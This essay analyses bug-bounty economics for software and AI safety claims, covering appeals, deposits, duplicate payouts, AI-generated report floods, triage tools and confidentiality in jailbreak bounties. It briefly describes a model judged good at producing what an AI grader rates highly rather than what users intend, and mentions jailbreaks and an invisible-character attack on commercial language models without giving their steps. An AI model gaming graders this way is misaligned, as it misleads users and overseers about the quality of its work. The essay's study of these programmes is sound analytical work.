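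A one-sided appeal makes more sense when the sponsor makes the first decision and is inclined to reject. Suppose the sponsor accepts half of the valid reports and 2% of the invalid ones, which leaves ten valid reports unpaid. If an outsider who is right 80% of the time decides the appeals, eight of those ten get paid, but so do about 16 more invalid reports.

Limiting the grounds for appeal would reduce that cost. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Someone could resolve most of these by pointing to a passage or a paper. Another 44% came from different expectations about experimental results or views of what matters, where a second expert would just add another opinion. A sponsor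 could therefore allow appeals only over facts the adjudicator missed, and settle severity by using the median of three independent scores.

AI models are a poor choice for making the final ruling on severity. A majority vote of 13 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is only as accurate as one judge who is right 77% of the time. Thirteen runs of the same model are not independent, since they share the model's biases. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

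### Why reporters send findings they haven't checked

So far the share of valid reports has been an assumption. It depends on how carefully reporters check their findings before submitting them, and most bounties give them no reason to check at all. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) show this with a simple model in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*.

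A reporter spends time t looking for flaws and finds D possible ones, of which a fraction Φ are real. The reporter can then spend time v checking, which settles I of them. Everything confirmed as real goes to the sponsor, and so does everything unchecked, which means the sponsor receives

- ΦD valid reports, and
- (1 − Φ)(D − I) invalid ones.

If the bounty is b and the reporter's time is worth W per unit, the reporter gains

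bΦD − W(t + v).

Checking time v only lowers the reporter's payoff. It doesn't increase the number of valid reports, because the reporter would have sent those anyway. The reporter's best choice is therefore v = 0, however large the bounty is.

The sponsor gains V from each valid report, pays a bounty b for it, and spends C on reading every report, valid or not. In the paper's numerical example, V is 10, C is 1, and one discovery in five is real. The sponsor does best with a bounty of 2.07. The formulas imply that, at that bounty, checking every discovery would cost reporters about 0.16 and save the sponsor about 1.14. Reporters don't check, because they would bear the whole cost and receive none of the saving.

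Laszka and colleagues compare three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only reporters whose past reports were mostly valid. A rate limit caps how many reports each person can send. Their own proposal, the "validation reward", raises the bounty but charges reporters for each invalid report. When some reporters were better at checking than others, the sponsor's gain rose by 31% with the threshold, 13% with the rate limit and 52% with the validation reward. The validation reward did best because it let each reporter check as much as was worthwhile for them, whereas the threshold held everyone to the same standard. A rate limit that was too strict could leave the sponsor worse off than no policy.

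These percentages come from invented parameters and a model in which the sponsor always rules correctly. The case for accuracy thresholds is weaker if the sponsor makes mistakes. Suppose a sponsor wrongly rejects one valid report in five and admits only people with at least 74% accuracy, the best threshold in the paper's simplest example. A reporter who had sent ten reports, all valid, would have about a one-in-three chance of falling below that threshold.

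The early data on invalid reports came from two companies that sell triage. Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. HackerOne reported that 54% of its submissions were invalid before it began restricting reporters, and around 25% afterwards. HackerOne had an interest in showing that its new features worked, and the percentage alone can't show how many valid reports those features kept out. A programme that went from 46 valid and 54 invalid reports to 30 valid and 10 invalid would show the same improvement while losing about a third of its valid reports.

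### The flood of 2026

AI tools have made it much easier to find possible flaws and write reports. Microsoft now receives around 10,000 submissions a month, ten times as many as before. The share of submissions with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. These figures come from Ellis's account of a conference talk by Joe Miller about running Microsoft's queue. Microsoft wasn't selling triage to other programmes, but Ellis comes from a company that does.

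Miller said that an engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist. At 24%, that comes to 2,400 hours a month, or about 15 people working full-time. When Microsoft received a thousand submissions a month, checking them at this rate would have taken only 1,000 hours, even if none had described a real problem. The work therefore more than doubled even though the percentage improved.

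Valid reports have increased too. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, up from $17 million to 344 the year before, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), chief executive Kara Sprague says payments to researchers on HackerOne rose 26% in the first half of 2026. HackerOne makes money from bounties, so Sprague has reason to stress that they still work, but Microsoft's payments also rose.

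Some sponsors have restricted reports rather than try to read them all. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", but gave no figure for the share of invalid reports. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, notes that earlier reports are unaffected and that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google also pointed researchers to a separate programme that pays for security improvements to the same projects. Curl had ended its bounty in January, and Hale reported that GitHub had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July.

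The model shows when closing a programme makes financial sense. Each report brings the sponsor an average of (V − b)Φ and costs C to read, so the bounty is worth running only if

Φ > C/(V − b).

In the paper's example, at least one report in eight has to be valid. The required share is usually lower for software. If checking a report takes an hour at $100, and a real flaw is worth $5,000 more to the sponsor than the reward, one valid report in 50 is enough to cover the cost of checking.

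A bounty on interpretability claims would need a much higher share of valid reports. Suppose checking a report takes $3,000 of computing and 20 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, and refuting the claim is worth $25,000 more than the reward. One report in five would have to be valid for the programme to break even. A number of invalid reports that Microsoft can handle could force such a programme to close within weeks.

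Ellis calls it a "Band-Aid" to restrict who may report flaws. He accepts this as a way to buy time, but thinks anyone who has found a real flaw should be able to report it. He still defends the principle behind Bugcrowd's queues, which was that a real vulnerability should never be dismissed. Wrongly accepting a report wastes an hour of checking, but wrongly dismissing one can mean that the sponsor misses the flaw, loses the reporter's goodwill and perhaps gets no warning before someone hostile finds it. He adds that this principle stops working when anyone can generate plausible reports in huge numbers, because the reports that look real take the most time to check.

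Private programmes keep out many of the poor reports, but they also exclude people with no track record. After Google raised its rewards in 2024, much of the improvement came from a few productive newcomers, whom a rule requiring a track record would have excluded. Private programmes also make it easy for a sponsor testing its own claim to avoid unfriendly critics.

### Using AI to sort the reports

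HackerOne and Bugcrowd both sell triage that uses AI, and Microsoft says it is investing heavily in it, as CPO Magazine's *Leak of Microsoft Meeting Documents Indicates Company Is Struggling to Keep Up* reports. Microsoft needs it for its own findings as well as outside reports, since its tests with Anthropic's Mythos model found over 200 flaws rated at least "important" in the first month.

The value of such a tool depends on what happens to the reports it flags as doubtful. Suppose it correctly dismisses 90% of empty reports and wrongly dismisses 5% of real ones. If Microsoft's monthly 10,000 were 2,400 empty reports and 7,600 real ones, the tool would save 2,160 hours of checking and discard 380 real flaws. That is less than six hours saved for each flaw lost, a poor trade-off by Ellis's principle. A tool that only moved doubtful reports to the back of the queue would lose no flaws permanently,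 provided someone eventually checked those reports.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI and human scores for research proposals and found that AI judges may match people's average scores without consistently telling stronger proposals from weaker ones. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its tool rates reports as severely, on average, as human staff do, even if it often ranks the reports in the wrong order.

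Using a second AI judge as a check doesn't necessarily help. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) asked people to rank pairs of research attempts that two automated judges had ranked differently, without telling them which model had produced each attempt. People agreed 63% of the time with the judge that used a detailed marking scheme, which was not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.109).

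Detecting whether AI wrote a report is easier than judging whether the reported flaw is real, but it can't replace that judgment. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), the best AI reviewers identified the origin of all 32 proposals they read. Four human experts recognised between 72% and 84% of the AI-written ones, depending on which model had written them. A sponsor could use such a detector to reject AI-written reports, but would also reject the valid ones. In a HackerOne survey that Sprague cites, 85% of researchers said they were building their AI skills.

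Reporters can also tailor their reports to the automated triage tool. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user intended. Someone who uses such a model to write bounty reports, and can run them through the triage tool for free, can keep revising a worthless report until it passes.

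AI triage is safest where it produces something a person can check. An agent that reruns the reporter's code and attaches the output saves an engineer time and lets them see its mistakes. Sprague says people are still better than AI at judging what a flaw means for the organisation affected. HackerOne sells that human judgement, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the TASTE results support a similar division of labour.

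### Deposits and fees

Sponsors could also make worthless reports unprofitable to send. Let R be the reward, c the cost of preparing a report, and d a deposit that the reporter loses if the report is invalid and gets back if it is valid. With a chance p of being valid, sending the report gains the reporter an average of

pR − (1 − p)d − c.

This is positive when

p > (c + d)/(R + d).

Suppose R is $5,000 and an AI tool can write a report for $1. With no deposit, a submitter profits on average from sending any report with more than a 0.02% chance of being valid. But a sponsor that spends $100 on each check and gains $5,000 from each real flaw should check only reports with at least a 2% chance. A report with a 0.1% chance is therefore worth sending, even though the sponsor would lose money on average by checking it.

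A deposit or a nonrefundable fee can close this gap. With a fee f, the break-even chance is (c + f)/R.

| Deposit | Chance of validity at which sending pays | Fee with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | None |
| $100 | 2% | $98 |
| $500 | 9% | $454 |
| $1,250 | 20% | $1,000 |

A $100 deposit is about enough for ordinary software. The interpretability programme that needs one in five reports to be valid would have to ask for about $1,250, which many students and researchers in poorer countries could not afford even if they were sure of getting it back.

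People who report flaws in Firedancer, software for running the Solana cryptocurrency network, pay a fee that is never returned. A fee is simpler than a deposit because nobody has to argue over returning it, and a slightly smaller sum discourages doubtful reports equally well. But people with valid reports also lose the fee, so a $1,000 fee would reduce a $5,000 reward to $4,000, whereas a deposit would be returned.

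Stuart Schechter proposed in 2002 that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues objected that this would keep many people from reporting at all. Their own charge for invalid reports has the same effect on incentives as a forfeited deposit, but a sponsor can deduct it from money the reporter has already earned, so nobody has to pay in advance. That works for regular reporters, but not for someone who has never earned anything and can simply refuse to pay.

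Deposits also work badly when adjudicators make mistakes. Suppose an adjudicator wrongly accepts one invalid report in five. Someone who submits a worthless report has a 20% chance of winning $5,000 and an 80% chance of losing the $1,250 deposit. On average they lose only the $1 the report cost to write, so even this large deposit barely discourages worthless reports. If the adjudicator also wrongly rejects one valid report in five, a reporter who is certain of a flaw has a 20% chance of losing $1,250. Better adjudication would help more than a larger deposit, and it may cost very little for flaws that code can confirm.

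A sponsor that judges reports itself shouldn't keep the deposits, because it would then gain $6,250 rather than $5,000 by rejecting a valid report. It could give forfeited deposits to charity or use them to pay independent adjudicators. It could also waive the deposit for anyone who has already submitted a valid report, or for a newcomer if a university or an established researcher vouches for them. Letting everyone submit one report without a deposit would be simpler, but a spammer could open a new account for each report unless the sponsor checked identities.

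## Duplicate reports

Software bounties usually pay the first valid report in full and later ones nothing, so a reporter can pay a deposit, prove a real flaw and still earn nothing because someone else reported it first. A company has little reason to pay for a second report, since it needs only one to fix a bug. That reasoning is weaker for a scientific claim, because a second team's refutation is also evidence that the first team was right.

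### Racing for one reward

Suppose n people search for a flaw that earns a reward R, and each has a chance q of finding it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and the sponsor then pays R once. If they are all equally fast, each can expect

R[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]/n.

The table uses a reward of $10,000 and a 20% chance of success for each person.

| Searchers | Chance that the sponsor learns of the flaw | Expected payment to each searcher | Chance that a finder is first |
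|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $2,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | $1,345 | 67% |
| 20 | 99% | $494 | 25% |

The sponsor benefits from having more searchers and never pays more than $10,000, while the searchers bear the cost of the repeated work. If each person's search takes $1,000 worth of time, then on average eight participants would each come out slightly ahead, but nine would each make a loss.

The rule also draws people to easy targets. Suppose a bounty covers two flaws, each worth $10,000, and each person has a 50% chance of finding the easy one if they look for it, or a 10% chance of finding the hard one. The only person looking for the hard flaw can expect $1,000. If nine people all look for the easy flaw, they can expect $1,109 each, so nobody has a reason to try the hard one until a tenth person arrives, even though four people would be enough to find the easy flaw 94% of the time.

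A race to report first also discourages checking. Suppose a reporter is 80% sure of a flaw and could settle the matter in three days. If the flaw is real, a rival has a 10% chance of reporting it on each of those days. Waiting lowers the reporter's chance of being first to 73%, which costs $10,000 × 0.8 × 0.27, or about $2,200 on average. Checking saves the reporter only 0.2 × $1,250, or $250 on average, by avoiding the loss of the deposit calculated earlier for an interpretability bounty. The payment rule therefore works against sponsors who want careful evidence of a systematic failure.

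Hunters complain about duplicates, though less than about slow replies. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, duplicates ranked fourth or fifth among 16 challenges (the paper's text and table differ). Six of the 24 interviewees blamed companies for leaving bugs unpatched, which gives others time to find them again. Three said duplicates mainly affect hunters who go after "the low hanging fruit".

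A sponsor can also avoid paying by saying it already knew about the flaw, and the reporter usually can't check. Four interviewees said it helped when the company added them to the earlier report, even without payment, because this showed the managers weren't lying. A sponsor could go further and give the adjudicator a dated list of known flaws before the bounty opens.

When the target is a claim, the sponsor should normally publish its list of known flaws. Repairing software may take months, but a company can add a caveat to a claim in an afternoon. If a company knew that its lie detector gave false alarms on quoted lies and kept advertising the detector without saying so, its prior knowledge is a poor reason not to pay the person who reported the flaw. A known jailbreak for questions about pathogens is an exception, since publishing it could help someone use it.

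### How often people find the same flaw

The largest count of duplicates comes from *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), which covers 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the project behind the Google Chrome browser, and 6,066 for Firefox. After the researchers removed repeat reports by the same person, duplicates made up 15.4% of the Chromium reports and 20.8% of the Firefox reports. The totals include reports from the browser makers' own staff.

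Rediscovery rates depend on how easy a flaw is to find, how many people are looking, and how long the flaw stays open. In Chromium, people rediscovered 8.6% of the flaws in released versions but only 4.3% of those in development versions, even though Atefi and colleagues conclude that the flaws in development versions were easier to find. Far fewer outsiders reported flaws in development versions (198, compared with 1,297 for released versions), and Google fixed those flaws in 12 days on average, compared with 81 for released versions.

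Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after a report, then declined slowly. The researchers infer that people find a limited set of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured the share of flaws that a second party also reported, rather than the share of reports that were duplicates. Across 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, the rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures are from the corrected version of the paper. The first version counted some duplicates that Google's automated tests generated, and the correction lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

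Poor records can also hide duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them. The duplicate rate that Herr and colleagues report for OpenSSL, 3.5% (two of 57 flaws), is therefore probably too low.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the think tank RAND, found less overlap in a different kind of data. It studied more than 200 exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, from a private group that kept its discoveries secret. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws that the group still held. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and about 40% over the 14 years of data.

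Much of the gap probably comes from which duplicates each study could detect. Herr and colleagues counted second reports to a company that was already working on a fix. Ablon and Bogart counted a match only when an outsider made the flaw public, so they missed anyone who found it and kept quiet. Their results are more relevant to how long a finding can stay secret than to how many duplicates a bounty will receive.

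A bounty on a single claim would probably receive more duplicates than either study suggests. People looking for flaws in a browser can spread out over millions of lines of code, but a claim about one lie detector can fail in only a few ways. People with the same training would try the same tests first.

Bounty hunters also spread out by moving between programmes. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed rewards from 35 programmes on HackerOne. By its measure, a hunter's expected payoff fell by about two thirds between the first bug in a programme and the tenth, because the chance of finding another bug fell faster than the rewards rose. Hunters who moved to other programmes avoided this decline. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

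Programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. This is compatible with the formula above, in which each extra searcher adds less than the one before, because the formula describes a search for one flaw. A large website contains more flaws and also attracts more people, so we can't infer from this data that doubling the number of hunters on the same website would double the number of rewarded bugs.

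Maillart and colleagues recommend focusing on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well, because each person sees only some of the flaws. OpenAI's loyalty bonuses instead encourage people to stay. For a sponsor testing one claim, the recommendation seems right, because someone who has already tried their best ideas on it has little left to find.

### Sharing the reward

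Some contests pay everyone who finds a flaw before the deadline. Code4rena, which runs contests to audit software, divides a fixed pot according to shares. Under the formula in Code4rena's *Awarding*, each of n people who find the same high-risk flaw receives

10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹/n shares.

Dividing by n splits the shares among the finders, and the factor 0.85 shrinks the total with every duplicate. The person with the best report gets a 30% bonus. In Code4rena's example, the only finder of one high-risk flaw earns $4,799, while the nineteen finders of another earn between $4 and $22 each, or $201 altogether.

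Equal sharing removes the reward for speed but doesn't raise anyone's average pay. If the finders split $10,000 equally, twenty searchers can still expect $494 each, the same as in a race. If the sponsor also shrinks the total by Code4rena's factor, that falls to about $313. Sharing gives people time to check their work, and shrinking the total gives them a stronger incentive to avoid obvious flaws. That incentive may be too strong, because an attacker is also likely to find a flaw that nineteen reporters have found. If everyone expects many others to report such a flaw and looks elsewhere, the sponsor may not hear about it.

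Code4rena shrinks the total partly to discourage people from submitting the same flaw under several names. The table compares this rule with others for a finding worth 10 shares, excluding bonuses.

| Rule | Two finders | Three finders | One finder posing as two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report takes all | 10 and 0 | 10, 0 and 0 | 10 |
| Code4rena | 4.25 each | 2.41 each | 8.5 |
| Cantina, points formula | 5.56 each | 3.85 each | 11.1 |
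| Cantina, prize-pot page | 4.5 each | 2.7 each | 9 |

Two pages of documentation from Cantina, another contest platform, give different rules. One gives each of n finders the full points divided by 1 + 0.8(n − 1). This penalizes honest duplicates less, but a sole finder can earn 11% more by posing as two people. The rule on the other page, *Prize-pot Distribution*, removes that incentive. A contest described in Nethermind's *Reward Distribution* also reduces the total paid for a flaw, by a quarter when three people find it.

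Code4rena's formula reliably deters people from reporting the same flaw under different names only if they expect to be the sole finder. If one other person has found the flaw, a single report earns 4.25 shares, while two reports under different names earn 2 × 2.41 = 4.82. The auditing firm Electisec says more generally that these formulas don't always discourage repeat submissions. A sponsor that splits rewards among duplicate reports should therefore also check identities.

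Pwn2Own, a contest in which people break into products on stage, pays less for a "collision", an attack that works but uses a known bug. At the Berlin event in May 2026, a team that attacked the AI software LiteLLM with known bugs earned $8,000, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026). That was a fifth of the $40,000 reward that SecurityWeek reports for a successful LiteLLM attack there. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* also describes an attack on Red Hat Linux that combined a new bug with a known one and earned $7,000.

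Security Point Break (2026) counted three collisions on Anthropic's Claude products at the event. It concluded that Anthropic was finding bugs before outsiders did, and that several teams were finding the same bugs. The collisions better support the second conclusion, because Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that someone had already disclosed two of the flaws to the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest. That person may have been another outsider.

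Maillart and colleagues describe another proposal, by Andy Ozment, to start the reward low and raise it steadily until someone reports a flaw. It still pays only the first person to report the flaw, so a finder who waits too long risks losing the reward to someone else. The final reward would also show roughly how hard the flaw was to find. But if people already rely on a claim, even a short delay in reporting a flaw leaves them relying on it for longer.

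### Estimating what nobody has found

Duplicates can help a sponsor estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two independent teams find 12 and 10 flaws, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it found a third of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of 30:

12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 flaws, so about 12 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

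The estimate is rough because only four flaws were in common. It would have been 40 with three in common and 20 with six. Four in common is compatible with a true total anywhere from 19 to about 90. The result is still useful, because a sponsor that saw 18 flaws and no duplicates would have even less reason to think the search was nearly complete.

The method also assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than any other flaw. This assumption fails when some flaws are easy to find, because both teams tend to find them. It is even less accurate when the teams use the same AI model, since they then look in the same places and miss the same flaws. Suppose a claim has 60 flaws and the model can recognise only 20 of them. If two teams find 12 and 10 of those 20, they will have about 6 in common, and the formula will give 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which leaves out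 the 40 flaws the model can't recognise.

Before such models existed, Ablon and Bogart similarly noted that discoveries of even deeply buried flaws could overlap heavily if researchers used the same techniques. Herr and colleagues count two discoveries made with the same tool as a rediscovery. This is right for judging how exposed a flaw is, because attackers can use the tool too, but wrong for estimating how many flaws remain.

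Overlap can also be too low when two groups tend to find different kinds of flaws. Atefi and colleagues found this difference between the flaws reported by outsiders and by browser makers' own staff. A sponsor that compared its staff's findings with outsiders' would see few matches and probably overestimate the total number of flaws. The safest comparison is between teams that look for the same kinds of flaws but use different models and methods.

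A sponsor can plant flaws to check whether teams work independently. Suppose it plants ten and two teams each find five. If the teams work independently, they should have two or three in common on average. If they find the same five, the sponsor should treat any estimate of the total number of flaws based on their overlap as a minimum.

None of this works unless reporters submit duplicates. If only the first report is paid, someone who hears that a rival has already reported a flaw has no reason to write it up. To get usable data, a sponsor would have to keep reports sealed until a deadline and pay something for each valid one.

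### When two objections are the same

The estimate also depends on what counts as a match. If an adjudicator decided that two of the four matches were pairs of different flaws, the estimated total would double to 60. The same decision determines how many people the sponsor has to pay.

Code4rena's *Judging criteria* treats two findings as duplicates if they have the same root cause, meaning that a reasonable fix for that cause would stop both attacks. A report that finds the cause but not the worst harm it could do may earn only part of the reward.

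For a claim, two objections can share a counterexample, a cause or a broken premise. Take the lie detector with a promised false-alarm rate of at most 1%:

- One reporter shows that it flags "The captain said the ship was safe, but he knew it wasn't", and another sends the same sentence. They have the same counterexample.
- A third reporter shows that it flags an honest summary of a forged letter. The counterexample is new, but the cause is the same, because the detector responds to lies that the answer only reports.
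- A fourth shows that it flags honest answers about poker. This has a different cause, though it also counts against the promised false-alarm rate.

Sponsors save money if they treat all objections to the same premise as duplicates, but reporters then earn less. Paying for each counterexample could be very expensive. If a sponsor claimed to have found the only circuit in the network where Méloux and colleagues found 85, the other 84 would all be counterexamples, and the sponsor could owe 84 rewards for one false claim. But if the sponsor paid only once for each premise, nobody would have a financial reason to report the poker counterexample after someone had been paid for the one about quoted lies.

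Grouping reports by cause usually works best, but Code4rena's test needs a change before it suits claims. A company can answer every objection by withdrawing the claim, which would make them all duplicates. The adjudicator should instead ask whether the smallest correction that answers the first objection also answers the second. Adding "except in answers that report someone else's lie" deals with the objections about the captain and the forged letter but not the one about poker, so the fourth reporter should earn a separate reward.

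### Paying for a second refutation

In software, a second report of the same bug adds little once an engineer has reproduced the crash. A refutation of a scientific claim may itself be wrong, so a second report from an independent team is useful as a replication. Suppose one claim in five is flawed, and a team reports a flaw in 80% of flawed claims and, by mistake, in 10% of sound ones. The chance that a claim is flawed is 67% after one report and 94% after a second, independent one. If both teams relied on the same AI model and would always make the same mistakes, the chance would still be 67% after the second report.

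The second report is therefore worth most when it uses different data and a different method. It is worth less when running code can settle the question, such as whether missed lies exceed a published threshold, because the adjudicator has already repeated the test.

No major bounty programme appears to pay a set fee for independent confirmation, though Pwn2Own's payments for collisions come close. A sponsor could offer something similar, such as a fifth of the reward for each duplicate report. If twenty people search and each has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, an average of about three besides the winner will find it. With a $10,000 reward, paying each of them $2,000 would add about $6,000, and paying only the first two would add about $3,400.

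The adjudicator should accept a confirmation only if the team submitted it before the first report became public and included its own data and code. Otherwise people could earn the fee by having an AI tool reword the first report.

A $2,000 payment won't persuade anyone to begin a check that costs $12,000, like the one in the earlier example of an interpretability claim. It mainly rewards people who have already done the work but weren't the first to report the flaw, and gives them a reason to send in results they would otherwise discard. If an important decision depends on a refutation, the sponsor should commission a replication and pay the full cost.

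That fee should be the same whatever the second team finds, because paying only for agreement would encourage teams to agree. A failure to confirm the flaw is also informative. In the example above, it lowers the chance that the claim is flawed from 67% to 31%.

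## Withheld findings and disclosure rules

Paying for confirmations helps only if people report what they find. A withheld finding is a real flaw that its finder, or a sponsor who knows about it, keeps from the people who rely on the claim. Finders usually withhold a flaw temporarily, hoping for a better offer. A sponsor can withhold one permanently by buying the report under a confidentiality agreement and leaving its public claim unchanged.

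### When waiting pays

Suppose a reporter could earn $10,000 today for a flaw in a company's lie detector, and expects the company to raise the reward to $15,000 in three months. If someone else reports the flaw first, the reporter gets nothing. With a monthly chance h of being beaten, waiting is worth

$15,000 × (1 − h)³.

The expected reward for waiting is about $12,860 at a monthly chance of 5%, which is better than reporting now, but $7,680 at 20%, which is worse. The two choices are equal at 12.6%. If the reporter expected the reward to double, waiting would be better at any monthly chance below 20.6%.

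On 9 July 2026, OpenAI doubled the prize in its biology bounty from $25,000 to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. Applications for the GPT-5.5 round had opened on 23 April. Someone who found a universal jailbreak that week and withheld it for eleven weeks could have earned twice as much, though they would then have had only 18 days before testing on GPT-5.5 closed. They could not have known that the prize would rise, but a finder who gave it a 50% chance would have expected $37,500 from waiting, before allowing for the risk that someone else would claim the prize first. Waiting would still have been worth more than an immediate $25,000 if that risk was below about 15% a month. OpenAI did not mention topping up earlier awards when it announced the increase. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone waited.

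People also hold flaws back for reasons other than money from the same sponsor. A contest such as Pwn2Own awards prizes on fixed dates, so a hunter with a working attack in January may keep it until May. An academic may prefer publishing to a prize that requires silence. Others look for someone else to buy the flaw. A commenter on Schneier's blog says, without giving evidence, that an exploit sells on the black market for ten to twenty times a company's $5,000 payment. Criminals have little use for evidence that a neuron is mislabelled, but a competitor might pay for proof that a rival's safety claim is false.

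Distrust lowers the value of a reward to the people who might earn it. A reporter who sees only a 60% chance that the sponsor will accept a valid report should value a $10,000 prize at $6,000. Ellis counts this distrust among the harms of wrongly dismissing a report, because the researcher learns that submitting to the queue isn't worth the effort. AI vendors have given researchers some grounds for distrust. Piao and colleagues report that one team told several providers of commercial language models that a single invisible character could disrupt their systems. The team got little response, and most of the providers didn't fix the problem at the time.

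### What faster rediscovery changes

AI is making it more likely that someone else will report a flaw first, at least in software. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it used to find a few a year. *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead* (2026), a talk at the British hacker festival EMF Camp, described ten people finding the same critical bug by accident within six weeks. If nine other people find a bug at random times over six weeks, a finder who waits one week to report it has a 19% chance of still being first. The speaker presumably picked that bug because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often people typically find the same bug.

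Faster rediscovery should make finders report sooner, but it also makes each day of waiting more dangerous to everyone else. A finder loses the reward only to people who report. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that someone else finds the flaw, and half of those people keep quiet or misuse it. The finder then has about a 10% chance each month of losing the reward, and waiting is worth $10,935, slightly more than reporting now. Over the three months, there is also a 27% chance that someone who won't report the flaw finds it.

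Interpretability claims probably lag behind this trend. Few people can check them, and fewer have access to a private model's activations, so someone who finds a flaw may face little competition. Finders would then be most tempted to wait before reporting flaws in the claims that are hardest to check.

### Removing the reason to wait

With back-payment, a company that raises its rewards also tops up the ones it has already paid. The reporter in the example could report now and still end up with $15,000, provided the promise reaches back far enough. OpenAI's security bounty made up the difference for the previous 30 days. If the company in the example promised the same, the reporter could wait two months, report, and collect the top-up a month later. With a 5% monthly chance that someone else reports the flaw first, this plan is worth $15,000 × 0.95², or about $13,540, which is more than waiting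 the full three months. The 30-day window cuts the delay by a month, but it also makes waiting worth more than reporting immediately at any monthly chance below 18.4%, up from 12.6%. A promise to top up every reward since the last change in rates would remove this incentive to wait, at a cost of $5,000 for each flaw the company had paid for in that time.

Falling rewards also remove the incentive to wait, but they badly underpay for flaws that take a long time to find. If a $10,000 reward falls by 10% a month, someone who finds a difficult flaw after a year of searching gets only $2,820, well below the $12,000 that a thorough check of an interpretability claim cost in the earlier example. A sponsor could instead keep the reward for each claim fixed and raise rates only for new claims. This would help less with jailbreaks, because a method that works on one model may also work on its successor.

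A sealed commitment protects reporters who need time to check their work. The reporter puts the report and a long random number through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The reporter then sends the fingerprint to the adjudicator, who records the date. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the fingerprint, but once the reporter hands over the report and the number, anyone can confirm that they match it. In the race described under duplicate reports, three days of checking cost an honest reporter about $2,200 on average. With a sealed commitment, the reporter could check first and keep their place. A sponsor could also seal its list of known flaws before the bounty opens, so that it can later prove it already knew about a flaw.

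A badly designed commitment would encourage people to withhold flaws. If the fingerprint held the reporter's place in the queue, and the company paid the rate that applied when the reporter opened the commitment, they could gain the full $15,000 by waiting three months, with no risk. The company should pay the rate on the day of the commitment and let the commitment lapse after, say, 14 days. It should also limit commitments per person, or someone could seal a hundred guesses and open only the one that turned out right.

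Of these remedies, back-payment is the easiest to adopt, since it needs no new machinery. Sealed commitments are more useful when checking takes weeks.

### When the sponsor keeps the secret

Software researchers originally accepted confidentiality as half of a bargain. Valsorda (2026), a developer of open-source cryptography, describes it this way: reporters offer insight and keep quiet long enough for a repair, and in return they expect a prompt response and credit. (Valsorda thinks the premises of this bargain no longer hold in 2026.)

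In a talk that Schneier recommends in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025), Kendra Albert argues that some companies steer reports into bounty platforms and then require agreements that can stop researchers from ever publishing. Albert wants platforms to ban such agreements. Schneier adds, as he first argued in 2007, that giving vendors time before publication works only while publication remains a threat.

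A bounty for finding flaws in a claim could leave the public worse off than no bounty if it permanently bans publication. Suppose outsiders working unpaid would find two of a company's ten false claims and publish both. A bounty attracts more people, who find six but are not allowed to publish any. The public is better off only if the company corrects more than two of the six on its own.

The biology bounties have the strictest terms. For its GPT-5 round, OpenAI required a confidentiality agreement covering all prompts, model answers, findings and communications, and it used the same wording for GPT-5.5. Participants in the ongoing programme also sign an agreement. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, so the company pays for them mainly under these confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's current biology bounty pays up to $35,000 and also requires an application or invitation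 and a confidentiality agreement, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

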